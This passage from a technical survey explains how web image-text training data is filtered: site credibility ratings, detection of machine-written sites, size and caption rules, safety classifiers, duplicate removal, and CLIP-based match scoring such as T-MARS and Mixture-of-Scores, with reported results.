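$$T=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,p_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Suppose the software extracts one true statement and two false ones from a site, but assigns only a 10% probability to having read the second false one correctly. The site then scores $1/2.1$, or about 0.48, instead of the one third it would score if every reading counted fully.

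In this method, the human judgement comes from the knowledge base, and only claims it covers can be checked. The method could not check the museum's local history or a report of last week's flood. A dishonest site could also copy thousands of correct facts to get a high score for its few false claims.

Eldifrawi and colleagues do something similar, but with web searches instead of a fixed database. For each article on a site, a language model compares the claims with search results and classes the article as factual, mixed or misleading. It also looks for propaganda, political bias and deceptive headlines. Articles from the latest year on the site have a weight of 1, those from the year before 1/2, and those from the year before that 1/3. A short decision tree then uses the weighted shares to rate the site's credibility as low, medium or high.

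The system's ratings matched Media Bias/Fact Check's on 88% of 300 sites, 100 from each of its three levels. Without the weighting by date, they matched on 83%. GPT-5.5, asked to rate each site from up to five of its articles, matched on 59%. On 60 sites whose articles were all newer than the language model, the system matched on 92%, so it doesn't depend on the model having memorized a site's reputation. The decision tree relied most on the share of factual articles, followed by the absence of propaganda. Page design contributed nothing and popularity almost nothing.

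The errors came from sites with few articles. Media Bias/Fact Check rates foxnews.com as low in credibility, but the system rated it as high because the dataset had only one article from the site, and that article was accurate and neutral. Among the 91 test sites whose errors the study examined, the system made no errors on sites with eight or more articles. Running four checks on each of eight articles per site would take about 1.3 billion language model calls for the 40 million hosts in a Common Crawl snapshot, plus the web searches. That is practical for a few thousand news sites but hardly for a first pass over the web.

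### Predicting expert ratings from text and links

A cheaper approach is to train a model on the sites that experts have rated and use it to predict ratings for the rest. Kondrup and colleagues tried this with different kinds of information and measured how far the predictions were from the combined expert rating, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Information used | Average error | Largest error |
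|---|---|---|
| None (the same guess for every site) | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| Domain name, rated by a language model | 0.162 | 0.765 |
| Domain name, rated by a language model with web search | 0.158 | 0.719 |
| Links | 0.128 | 0.763 |
| Page text | 0.118 | 0.506 |
| Text and links | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| Text and links over three months | 0.107 | 0.515 |

The model for links is a graph neural network, which describes each site partly by its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. The best combination has about a third less error than blind guessing. Its largest error is still half the scale, enough to rate an unreliable site as respectable.

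Links also go out of date quickly. Only 19% of the links in three consecutive monthly maps appeared in all three. A classifier that used only links fell from 73% accuracy in the month it was trained on to 48% the next month, while one that also used text stayed at 81%.

Asking a language model to judge a website by its domain name was barely better than guessing. GPT-5-mini also refused to rate about a fifth of the expert-rated sites, nearly always because it lacked information about them. With web search, it refused to rate about 5%.

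Language models seem to do much better when they only have to identify the most and least reliable sites. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models flagged 85 to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard calls unreliable, and they were right about more than 90% of the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check puts in its highest or lowest class. However, they called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. A vote among several models probably wouldn't remove such a bias, since Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an audit of nine models whose ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings.

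*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports the highest figure, a correlation of 0.88 between a vision-language model's trust in news brands and professional ratings. But the test covered only eight brands, and the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

Unreliable sites increasingly imitate the style of good journalism, which weakens any method that relies on text. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) uses data on which sites people share in the same Telegram chats, where unreliable sites tend to appear together. Adding this network to a text-based classifier raised its accuracy by a relative 13–14%, to 0.63. That is still far too low for deleting sites automatically, but a retrieval system can use scores like these to rank doubtful sites lower for a particular question.

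### Machine-written sites

Language models have made it easier to imitate legitimate websites. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had together published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

The system finds such sites with Binoculars, a free detector that needs no training examples. Binoculars measures how surprising a text is to one language model, then divides that by how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. Machine-written text tends to give a low ratio. The system removes text that recurs across the site, keeps English pages with enough continuous prose, and runs the detector on 15 of them. A simple classifier then labels the site based on the spread of the 15 scores.

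On test sites of known origin, the system missed up to 15.2% of machine-written sites when it checked one page from each, but only up to 1.5% when it checked fifteen. With fifteen pages, it wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human-written sites. One of these hosts the text of the Bible, which is predictable to language models because it appears so often in their training data.

This works only if the detector's errors on different pages are mostly independent. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms cluster on particular domains, apparently because page templates trigger them, so removing the repeated text is essential. The method also needs a fair amount of prose from each site. Only about 117,000 of the 1.3 million sampled sites had 15 suitable pages, and the others were not judged.

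Among sites that Common Crawl first archived in the second half of 2022, He and Govindan classed 2.0% as mostly machine-written. The share reached 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for the first half of 2026. The recent fall is probably not real, because the last figure is based on only 2,839 sites and the detector fails on the newest models. It flagged none of 67 sites that the team made with the website builder Wix in September 2026, and none of those they made with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3.

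Pangram, a commercial detector, correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small follow-up test. But checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram flagged only 58 of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had documented as AI-generated. It may have missed the other 47, or people may have written some of them.

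Machine-written text is much harder to detect outside English. Visokay and colleagues used a free version of Pangram that, in tests, caught about 72% of fully machine-written text in English but 36% in other languages. On pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Visokay and colleagues correct for such errors in their overall estimates, but a filter that deleted every flagged page would not. Even after correction, the estimated share of machine-written pages ranges from 5.8% on .gov domains to 29.5% on .com.

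A machine-written site can still be a good one. Many that He and Govindan found belong to plumbers, clinics and other small businesses, whose pages may well be accurate and carry genuine photographs. A filter that removes all machine-written sites would select pages by how their text was produced, which is only loosely related to whether an image-text pair is useful.

### Which methods have faced a training test

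Link ranking is the only one of these methods with direct evidence from trained models, and those models were text-only. Ostendorff tested page averages against quality classifiers. Eldifrawi, Kondrup, Keßler and their colleagues tested their systems against credibility ratings, and He and Govindan tested theirs on sites of known origin. A good result in any of these tests doesn't show that a multimodal model would learn more from the sites that remain after filtering.

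Developers of multimodal models filter by site. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *DanQing*, used a hand-made blacklist of low-quality websites, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindVL*, list filtering by web address among their steps for image-text pairs. Both teams also used many other filters, so their models' scores reflect the whole process rather than site filtering alone.

Many sites store their pictures on image servers shared with other sites, so an image's address often doesn't identify the page it came from. Scoring pairs by site therefore requires a dataset that also records each page's address.

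### Sites that change after someone has judged them

A rating describes a site as it was on a particular day. He and Govindan examined 2,470 machine-written sites from Bing's search results and found that 1,669 had archived pages from before 2023. Of these, 326 had apparently been unused or parked, and another 229 had gone inactive between 2020 and 2022. For example, cgs.org once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, and later hosted generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Links made to the former owner's site can still raise the new one in a link ranking, so old sites need fresh checks as much as new ones do.

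The same problem affects datasets of image addresses, such as LAION-5B and DataComp. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) points out that whoever controls an address at the time of download decides what the user receives. The owner may have replaced the picture, or the domain may have expired and passed to someone with bad intentions. A filter that ran on the original file would not detect the new content.

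Stored hashes make it possible to detect files that have changed since they were collected. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's bytes, and changing even one byte gives a different string. The dataset's makers store the hash of each image when they collect it. Anyone who downloads the image later computes the hash again and discards the file if the two differ. The operator of a search index can do the same with pages and send any that have changed back through the filters.

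Strict hash checking discards good images when a site resizes or recompresses them, because this changes their hashes. A matching hash also doesn't measure quality, so an image whose original caption named the wrong city will still pass the check.

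## Simple rules and duplicate removal

Even a good site has some bad image-text pairs, so the software also has to test each pair. The first tests count words, measure images and look for copies. They are crude but fast, and they don't check whether the text describes the image.

### Rules for captions and images

DataComp's "basic filtering" keeps an image-text pair if the caption is in English and has more than two words and more than five characters. The image's shorter side must also be over 200 pixels, and its longer side must be less than three times the shorter. Gadre and colleagues applied these rules separately to the pool of 128 million pairs. The caption-length rule kept 68%, the image rules 61% and the language rule 49%. Together they kept 23%. If the rules were unrelated, 20% would pass, so a pair that passes one rule is only slightly more likely than average to pass the others.

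Other datasets use different limits. DanQing (Shen and colleagues) is a Chinese dataset for training CLIP-style models, and *WAON* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2025) is a Japanese one. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) prepares images for an image-generation model.

| Dataset | Smallest image | Most elongated shape | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp, basic filtering | 200 pixels on the shorter side | 3:1 | over two words and five characters |
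| DanQing | 100 pixels on the shorter side | 3:1 | 5 to 60 words |
| WAON | 150 pixels on each side | 2:1 | at least one Japanese character |
| MONET | 512 × 512 pixels | no limit given | no rule, because models rewrite the captions |

DataComp's models shrink every image to 224 pixels, so their training images need to be little more than 200 pixels in size. A model that generates large images needs large training images. Besides a minimum size, Aubin and colleagues required a minimum score from a model that predicts how attractive an image is. Together, the two rules kept only about 3% of the 2.85 billion pairs from their two largest sources.

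The caption-length rule removes "IMG_2187.jpg", which counts as one word, but it can also remove "Eiffel Tower". Gadre and colleagues describe the limit in one place as more than two words and in another as at least two, and "Eiffel Tower" passes only under the second. They also count words by splitting at spaces, so a whole Chinese sentence counts as one word. The size rule removes icons and thumbnails, including the occasional small photograph of a rare subject. The shape rule removes banners and dividing lines, but also panoramas and comic strips.

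Language detection is unreliable on alt-text. Of the same 128 million pairs, the detector fastText classified 63.0 million as English, while cld3 classified only 25.6 million. Many captions are probably too short to classify, or are names such as "Porsche Cayman S" that belong to no particular language. Filtering for English with either detector also discards correct captions in every other language.

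Repetition is harder to catch with a simple rule. One possible measure is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i P(c_i)\log_2 P(c_i)$$

Here $P(c_i)$ is the share of the caption made up of word $c_i$. A caption that repeats one word has an entropy of 0. The spam caption "shoes buy shoes cheap shoes online sale" scores 2.13 bits, while a caption of seven different words would score 2.81. But a caption of four different words scores 2, so any cut-off that removes this spam caption also removes every good four-word caption.

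Shen and colleagues set their text cut-off at 0.0006. If they calculated token frequencies within each caption, this cut-off would remove only captions that repeat a single token (a word or part of a word), yet it removed 7% of the captions tested. They probably used token frequencies from the whole dataset, in which case the rule removes captions made of a few rare words rather than repetitive ones.

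They also calculated the entropy of each image from the brightness of its pixels and removed images below 3 bits. This removes blank and nearly blank pictures, but also any drawing in pure black and white, since two brightness values can give at most 1 bit. A separate blur test checks for sharp edges, so it is likely to reject some good photographs of fog.

### Safety classifiers

Safety classifiers screen for obscene, threatening or sexually explicit material. Gadre and colleagues scored each caption for seven kinds of unsafe language with a model called Detoxify and discarded the image-caption pair if any score exceeded 0.1. In a sample of a million captions, 1.4% exceeded that threshold for insults, while a threshold of 0.01 would have flagged 35%. At 0.1 the model still missed some unsafe captions, and it handled multilingual text, acronyms and innuendo poorly.

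Their image classifier flagged 14.4% of 40,000 images, while Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5%, so Google's detector passed at least three quarters of the images that their classifier flagged. Aubin and colleagues found that one of their detectors often rejected paintings and sculptures of nudes. They used three detectors and removed an image if any one flagged it. This lets fewer unsafe images through, but it also removes a safe image whenever any of the three wrongly flags it. That is reasonable if keeping an unsafe image does more harm than losing a good one.

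### Three ways to find duplicates

**Exact matching** compares web addresses or cryptographic hashes. Two shops' copies of a manufacturer's photo have the same hash if the files are identical, but not if one shop has compressed its copy again. Comparing addresses takes even less computation but misses copies stored elsewhere.

**Perceptual hashing** compares what the pictures roughly look like. The usual method, pHash, turns an image grey, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels and describes it as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and writes 1 for each whose strength is above the median and 0 for the rest. The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ:

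$$d(h,h')=\sum_{b=1}^{64}\mathbf{1}[h_b\neq h'_b]$$

For example, 10110010 and 10110110 are at distance 1. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) treats images at a distance of 2 or less as duplicates. The recompressed shop photo would normally fall within that limit, but a mirrored or heavily cropped copy often wouldn't. The method can also mark different objects on plain backgrounds as duplicates. Aubin and colleagues show a pill icon, a shoe and a memory card, each centred on white, whose pHash values are at distance 1.

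**Embedding-based matching** uses a neural network that gives copies similar vectors. Aubin and colleagues used a network trained to detect copies, and they merged images whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. This caught mirrored, cropped and recoloured versions that pHash missed. But two bar charts with the same design and entirely different data scored 0.92, although their pHash values were 20 bits apart. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, reduces this problem by also comparing text extracted from the images by software.

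The share of duplicates found depends heavily on the choice of network. In a test by Gadre and colleagues, a specialised copy detector found 80% of the duplicates and CLIP found 2%, with each set so that 90% of its matches were correct. CLIP's vectors reflect what a picture is about, so two different photographs of one landmark can be matched as copies. Shen and colleagues used a Chinese CLIP model for DanQing and deliberately removed images with similar meanings as well as copies, so some of their "duplicates" were probably different photographs.

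*Institutional Books* (2026) uses hashes first, then applies embeddings, which need more computation, only to the remaining images. Checking every image against every other would take about 12 million billion comparisons even for the 155 million pairs in the finished WAON dataset. Sugiura and colleagues therefore removed only images with identical perceptual hashes, which a lookup can find without comparing images two at a time. Aubin and colleagues used a search index to check each image against just its 64 nearest neighbours.

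Duplicate removal also needs a rule for which copy to keep. WAON keeps the first copy it encounters, and MONET keeps one with high resolution and a high attractiveness score. *VL-Dedup* (2026) describes the FairDeDup method, which chooses copies so that the dataset stays balanced across sensitive concepts.

Removing duplicates helps a CLIP model only modestly. On the pool of 128 million pairs, Gadre and colleagues removed 22% as duplicates and raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 19.5%. After filtering by CLIP score, the same step raised it only from 28.5% to 28.8%, and a much stricter setting lowered it to 25.2%. They kept the copy with the highest CLIP score from each set of duplicates, so some of the gain on the unfiltered pool may have come from better captions. For models that generate images, removing duplicates also reduces memorisation.

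### Keeping test images out

A model that has trained on its test images can score well by remembering them. Developers therefore search the training data for copies of test images, which is a separate task from removing duplicates within the training data. Gadre and colleagues' copy detector flagged about 2.8% of all downloads, or some 470 million images. That is an average of more than 600 matches for each of the roughly 700,000 images in their tests. Many were probably lookalikes, but losing 3% of the pool does little harm compared with an unreliable test. Sugiura and colleagues removed only training images whose perceptual hash matched that of a test image, a weaker safeguard because it can miss cropped copies.

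### Where the pairs go

DataComp's candidate pool, called CommonPool, lost most of its candidates before anyone assessed their quality.

| Stage of CommonPool | Pairs left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct pairs of address and text | 88 billion | |
| Downloads attempted | 40 billion | 48 billion (55%) |
| Downloads that succeeded | 16.8 billion | 23.2 billion (58%) |
| Safety classifiers | 13.6 billion | 3.2 billion (19%) |
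| Test-image removal | 13.1 billion | 0.5 billion (4%) |
| Random sampling | 12.8 billion | 0.3 billion (2%) |

Gadre and colleagues never tried to download, or couldn't download, about 95% of the candidate pairs missing from the finished pool. Safety and test-image checks removed most of the other 5%, and a small random cut removed the rest. The team applied no quality filters, because the pool exists to test them. They shuffled the candidates before downloading, so trying all 88 billion would presumably have yielded about 37 billion images. Basic filtering would cut the finished pool to roughly 3 billion pairs, and models trained on that selection do somewhat better than models trained on the whole pool.

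DanQing's figures include the quality filters.

| Stage of DanQing | Pairs left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese pairs from Common Crawl | 1,047.1 million | |
| First checks on language, safety, site and text length | 706.1 million | 341.0 million (33%) |
| Downloads that succeeded | 475.1 million | 231.0 million (33%) |
| Further text rules | 397.2 million | 77.9 million (16%) |
| Image size, shape, blur and entropy | 316.4 million | 80.8 million (20%) |
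| Duplicates within each batch | 186.0 million | 130.3 million (41%) |
| Unsafe images | 178.6 million | 7.4 million (4%) |
| Image-text matching | 154.3 million | 24.3 million (14%) |
| Duplicates across batches | 99.9 million | 54.4 million (35%) |

The 947 million missing pairs may not all have been noise, although Shen and colleagues describe the whole reduction as removing 90% of the original noise. Failed downloads account for 24% of the missing pairs, and some of those dead links may have led to good images. Another 20% were duplicates. The remaining 56% failed a safety, site or quality check, mostly before the download. The image-text match, the only test of whether a caption fits its picture, removed less than 3%.

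Failed downloads were less common for DanQing than for CommonPool, probably because DanQing's links date from 2024 and 2025, while CommonPool's go back to 2014. By June 2025, Sugiura and colleagues could download only 85 million of the 120 million Japanese pairs in a revised version of LAION-5B.

### Why cheap tests run first

Suppose test A costs $a$ per item and keeps a share $p$, while test B costs $b$ and keeps a share $q$. Running A first costs $a+pb$ per item, and running B first costs $b+qa$. A should go first if

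$$\frac{a}{1-p}<\frac{b}{1-q}$$

The test that uses less compute per rejected pair runs first. If counting words takes 1 unit of compute per pair and keeps 68% of pairs, it uses about 3 units per rejection. If computing a CLIP score takes 1,000 units per pair and keeps 30%, it uses about 1,400 units per rejection.

Text rules can also run before the download, which is an advantage. DanQing's first checks avoided 341 million download attempts. Its later text rules ran only after the download, although the text was already available. Running them before it would have avoided roughly another 116 million attempts, if captions that fail these rules are no more likely than others to have dead links.

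WAON starts filtering even earlier, at the web page. Sugiura and colleagues read the language label in each page's HTML and ran a language detector only on pages labelled Japanese. A full page gives the detector far more text than a caption does, but this method misses Japanese pages with the wrong label. They then extracted the image-text pairs and removed repeated combinations of address and caption before downloading any images. Next, they applied size, shape and safety checks, followed by perceptual hashing and image-text matching. Finally, they removed duplicates across the six Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. The newest snapshot contributed 37.4 million pairs and the oldest only 15.4 million. They don't report how many pairs each step removed.

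When each test judges pairs separately, the order of the tests affects only the amount of computation, but when duplicates are also removed, the order can change which pairs are kept. Suppose one copy of a photograph has the caption "Summer sale, order today" and another has "A heron catching a fish". If the software keeps only the copy with the sale caption and then checks whether image and text match, it discards that copy too. WAON and DanQing can both lose good pairs this way, because they remove duplicates before checking the match. Keeping the copy with the best CLIP score avoids this problem, but the software then has to score every copy.

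### Interleaved documents

Rules about an image's size and shape carry over easily to interleaved documents. WAON's limits of 150 pixels and 2:1 come from mmC4, an open collection of such documents. But documents need a different rule for what to remove when an image fails. In an image-text pair, a bad image makes the text useless, so the whole pair is removed. If one bad image removed a whole document, a page with five images would have only an 8% chance of surviving DataComp's image rules, assuming each image passes independently 61% of the time. It makes more sense to remove the image and keep the rest of the document. Unsafe images are an exception, because the text around them may also be unsafe.

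Length limits designed for captions don't suit paragraphs, so filters need to apply text rules to the whole article and remove menu lines and other boilerplate separately. Duplicate removal also has to handle text and images separately, because a repeated image often appears with new text.

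## Scoring how well image and text match

CLIP-score filtering checks whether a caption fits its picture, which none of the rules so far do. An existing CLIP model encodes the picture and the caption as vectors, and the filter computes the cosine between them. The filter keeps pairs whose cosine exceeds a fixed value or ranks, for example, in the top 30% of the pool.

Real CLIP vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a photograph of a bicycle gets the vector (2, 1, 2), the caption "red bicycle against a wall" gets (2, 2, 1), and the caption "IMG_2187.jpg" gets (2, 1, −2). Each vector has length 3, because its squares add up to 9. The two cosines are

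$$\frac{2\cdot 2+1\cdot 2+2\cdot 1}{3\cdot 3}=\frac{8}{9}\approx 0.89\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2\cdot 2+1\cdot 1+2\cdot(-2)}{3\cdot 3}=\frac{1}{9}\approx 0.11$$

Any cut-off between 0.11 and 0.89 keeps the description and discards the file name.

### Why a cut-off doesn't carry over

LAION's cut-off of 0.28 for English pairs applies to scores from ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model from OpenAI. OpenAI had not yet released its larger CLIP models when Schuhmann and colleagues started. They used a multilingual version of the model and a cut-off of 0.26 for all other pairs.

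These values mean little for any other model. Gadre and colleagues list the cosine a pair needs to be in the top share of DataComp's pool, according to two OpenAI models:

| Share of pool kept | Cut-off with ViT-B/32 | Cut-off with ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |

In practice, scores lie close together, so raising the cut-off for ViT-B/32 from 0.281 to 0.300 removes a third of the pairs that passed at 0.281. With the larger ViT-L/14, a cut-off of 0.281 would keep only about 15% of the pool, compared with 30% for ViT-B/32.

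The overall level of similarity scores differs between CLIP models because training doesn't set it. CLIP's loss depends only on the differences between similarities in a batch, so adding 0.05 to every similarity would leave the loss unchanged. The gap between two models also varies by dataset, so subtracting a constant doesn't convert one model's scores into another's. ViT-L/14's average score is 0.038 lower than ViT-B/32's on CC12M, a set of filtered web images with alt-text, but 0.064 lower on YFCC15M, a set of photographs from a photo-sharing site.

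A high average score is also a poor guide to how useful a dataset is. Of four collections that Gadre and colleagues compared, Shutterstock's stock photographs had the highest average score. But a CLIP model trained on five million of its image-text pairs reached 21.0% accuracy on ImageNet, less than the 22.6% for YFCC15M, which had the lowest average score.

Keeping a fixed percentage of pairs avoids the conversion problem, but it discards the same share of a clean pool as of a dirty one. *T-MARS* reports a test on 64 million pairs from LAION-400M, a dataset already filtered by CLIP score. Scoring the pairs again and keeping the top half lowered the trained model's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 25.7%.

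The two kinds of cut-off can also be hard to compare. A cut-off of 0.281 keeps 30% of DataComp's pool, but Schuhmann and colleagues report that almost the same value removed around 90% of their candidates. They may have counted images that failed to download. For DataComp, 42% of downloads succeeded, so counting the failures as removed would reduce the share kept from 30% to just under 13%.

An image can match its caption well and still be unsafe or illegal. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* reports that the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B led its makers to release a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in 2024. The cleaned version has about 5.5 billion image-text pairs.

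### Text printed in the image

Images that show only printed text can get high CLIP scores, because CLIP's image encoder learns to recognize some written words. For example, a book cover scores well when its caption is the book's title.

*T-MARS* examined 500 image-caption pairs from LAION and found that in about a fifth of them, only the text printed in the image matched the caption. In about another fifth, both the printed text and the rest of the image matched, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". Deleting every image whose printed text matches its caption would remove both groups.

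T-MARS hides the text before scoring:

1. A text detector finds the areas of the image that contain writing. It doesn't read them, which makes it about ten times cheaper than software that does.
2. The software paints over each area with the average colour of the pixels around it.
3. A CLIP model scores the painted-over image against the original caption, and the filter discards low-scoring pairs.

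Without the text in the image, the book cover no longer matches its caption, while the wine bottle is still recognizable as a wine bottle. Training then uses the original images, including the text in them.

To find out which pairs do harm, the team started with 180,000 captioned photographs, added pairs of one kind at a time and measured accuracy on a ten-category test. The last column of the table gives the slope, which is the change in accuracy per million pairs added. A positive slope means the added pairs helped.

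| What matches the caption | Share of the 500 pairs | Removed by T-MARS | Effect of adding such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture, which has no text | 46.7% | 76 of 234 | +0.23 |
| The picture, which also has unrelated text | 9.8% | not reported | +0.24 |
| Both the picture and its text | 19.1% | 50 of 96 | +0.27 |
| Only the text | 20.7% | 95 of 103 | −0.89 |
| Nothing | 3.7% | not reported | −0.80 |

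Image-text pairs that matched only through text printed in the image did as much harm as mismatched pairs. These text-matched pairs were made by printing captions on unrelated pictures, so real book covers may be less harmful. Removing one bad pair helped about as much as adding three good ones.

T-MARS removed nearly all the text-only pairs, but also half of the pairs in which picture and text both matched and a third of the ordinary photographs. Much of that loss comes from the cut-off, which discarded half of the sample (250 pairs) when only about 120 were bad.

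Masking still gave a large gain. On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS reached 33.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 27.3% for keeping the top 30% by CLIP score and 29.4% for deleting images whose text matches the caption. Masking alone therefore gained 5.7 points over CLIP scoring, while the paper's headline gain of 6.5 points comes from combining T-MARS with another filter. On the 64 million LAION pairs, a second round of plain CLIP scoring slightly lowered accuracy, but keeping the half that scored highest after masking raised it from 26.3% to 32.5%.

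A simpler idea is to discard the highest-scoring pairs as well as the lowest. Gadre and colleagues removed the top 1%, 2% or 5% of pairs along with the bottom 70%. The average benchmark score rose by at most 0.5 points on the smallest pool and fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the second-smallest, so extreme scores alone don't identify the bad pairs.

### Captions that match almost anything

The caption "photo" fits nearly every photograph, so it can get a fairly high CLIP score with any of them. Pictures can be generic too. A plain ring on a white background matches "white", "empty" and "circle" about equally well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, correct for this by asking how well the image and the caption match other pairs. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, the corrected score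 of pair $i$ is

$$s_{ii}-\frac{\tau}{2}\left[\log\sum_{j}\exp\frac{s_{ij}}{\tau}+\log\sum_{j}\exp\frac{s_{ji}}{\tau}\right]$$

The first sum compares the image with every text in a random batch, and the second compares the text with every image. Apart from its sign and the factor $\tau$, the score is CLIP's training loss for the pair. The temperature $\tau$ and the batch size come from the CLIP model used for scoring, and the score is an average over ten batches.

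This example uses only the caption's half of the correction, with a batch of 32,768 pairs and a temperature of 0.01. Suppose the caption "photo" has a cosine of 0.30 with its own picture and 0.22 with each of the others. The sum is then about twelve times as large as it would be with its own picture alone, so the corrected score is $-0.01\times\log 12$, or about −0.025. Suppose "sheep on a green hillside" has a cosine of 0.28 with its own picture and 0.12 with each of the others. The other pictures add almost nothing to the sum, so the corrected score is practically 0. The sheep caption therefore ranks above "photo" after the correction, although its plain score is lower.

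The correction needs very little extra computation, because the software has already computed the vectors. Wang and colleagues tested it on the 110 million pairs they could still download from DataComp's pool of 128 million. Keeping the top 30% by corrected score instead of CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.4% to 27.9% and the average over all 38 tests from 32.2% to 32.9%.

They also reran T-MARS on the same images, which allows a comparison with every filter keeping 22 million pairs:

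| Filter | Scoring model | ImageNet | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 110 million pairs) | | 17.3% | 25.6% |
| CLIP score | ViT-L/14 | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| Corrected score | ViT-L/14 | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| CLIP score | ViT-B/32 | 27.0% | 32.2% |
| Corrected score | ViT-B/32 | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| T-MARS | probably ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 34.1% |

T-MARS leads even when all the filters keep the same number of pairs, so its advantage doesn't come from a stricter cut-off, but some of it may come from the scoring model. On DataComp, T-MARS used a cut-off of 0.281 and kept about 20% of the pool. With ViT-L/14, that cut-off would keep only about 15% even without masking, which suggests that T-MARS used ViT-B/32, the better scorer in this table. Compared with plain ViT-B/32 scoring, masking gains 3.8 points on ImageNet and the correction gains 1.9.

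The correction can't replace masking. A book cover with an unusual title matches its own caption and no other, so it still gets a high corrected score. Wang and colleagues found many images dominated by text among the pairs that scored highly. They removed these with a second score, which favours images that resemble the training images of the test tasks. With both scores and ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy rose to 31.7% and the average to 35.0%. Selecting images this way fits the data to the tests, much as DataComp's image filter does, and it accounts for most of the paper's headline gain of 5.3 points.

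### Combining several scorers

ViT-B/32 is much worse than ViT-L/14 at recognising ImageNet photographs (63% against 75%), yet in the table above, filtering with it produced better training data. Picking a scorer by its ImageNet accuracy is therefore unreliable. In *Mixture-of-Scores*, a paper at the 2025 computer vision conference ICCV, Wu, Tan and colleagues studied how much the choice of scorer matters. They scored 2.8 million pairs with 18 models, including CLIP variants and versions of BLIP, a model also trained to write captions.

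The scorers agreed most on very good and very bad pairs, and least on pairs with partly matching captions, rare objects or crowded scenes. When Wu and colleagues listed the worst pairs according to each model, the lists had almost nothing in common, even when each covered half the dataset. The formula suggests that a pair had to appear on all 18 lists to count as shared. If so, the result overstates the disagreement, because a single scorer with unusual rankings could eliminate the overlap.

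The best scorer also depends on the task. Data chosen by CLIP models tended to be better for ImageNet, while data chosen by BLIP models tended to be better for matching images with captions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the scorers' training explains this, since some BLIP versions had extra training on captions of common objects.

Mixture-of-Scores replaces the single score with a weighted average, giving less weight to scorers that disagree with the rest. For one pair with scores $S^1,\dots,S^M$, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the method computes

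$$d^k=-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\left|S^k-S^j\right|,\qquad w^k=\frac{\exp(d^k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(d^j/\tau)},\qquad S=\sum_k w^kS^k$$

Here $w^k$ is the weight of scorer $k$, and $d^k$ is lower the further that scorer is from the others. The temperature $\tau$ runs from 0.5 for the pairs with the most agreement to 1.5 for those with the least, and a higher value makes the weights more equal.

Suppose three models give a pair 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The values of $d$ are −0.35, −0.30 and −0.55. For scores this far apart, $\tau$ would be about 1.4, which gives weights of 34%, 36% and 30%. The combined score is 0.585, compared with 0.567 for a plain average, so the outlier loses very little influence. (The paper's printed code leaves out the minus sign, so anyone who copies it will give outliers more weight instead of less.)

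The larger test, in the *Supplementary Material of Mixture-of-Scores*, used 100 million LAION pairs and eight scorers. These are the results of removing the worst 30%:

| Scorer | ImageNet | Finding the caption for a picture (Flickr30K) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no filtering) | 61.1% | 70.2% |
| Best single scorer for ImageNet (EVA-CLIP) | 64.6% | 76.8% |
| Best single scorer for Flickr30K (BLIP-2) | 63.5% | 79.2% |
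| Mixture-of-Scores | 65.3% | 81.0% |

Mixture-of-Scores came first on all eight tests, beating the best single scorer on each by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Most of the improvement over unfiltered data therefore comes from using any decent scorer. Removing more than 30% of the pairs gave worse results than no filtering, presumably because they had already passed LAION's filter and most were useful.

The evidence for the weighting scheme is weaker than the evidence for combining scorers. On the 2.8 million pairs, Mixture-of-Scores reached 15.6% on ImageNet and a plain average of the same 18 scores reached 14.5%, a large gap for two methods with such similar weights. Wu and colleagues don't report how much results varied between repeated runs. One set of four scorers reached 17.8%, well above all 18 together and above the 15.9% for four chosen at random, although Wu and colleagues write that users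 needn't worry about which scorers to combine.

They also trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, after removing only the worst 10% of the 2.8 million pairs. Filtering with the best single scorer raised its accuracy on a question-answering test from 69.3% to 71.5%, and filtering with Mixture-of-Scores raised it to 73.8%. This is one of the few experiments to show that filtering alone, without new data or a different mixture, can improve a model that writes text.

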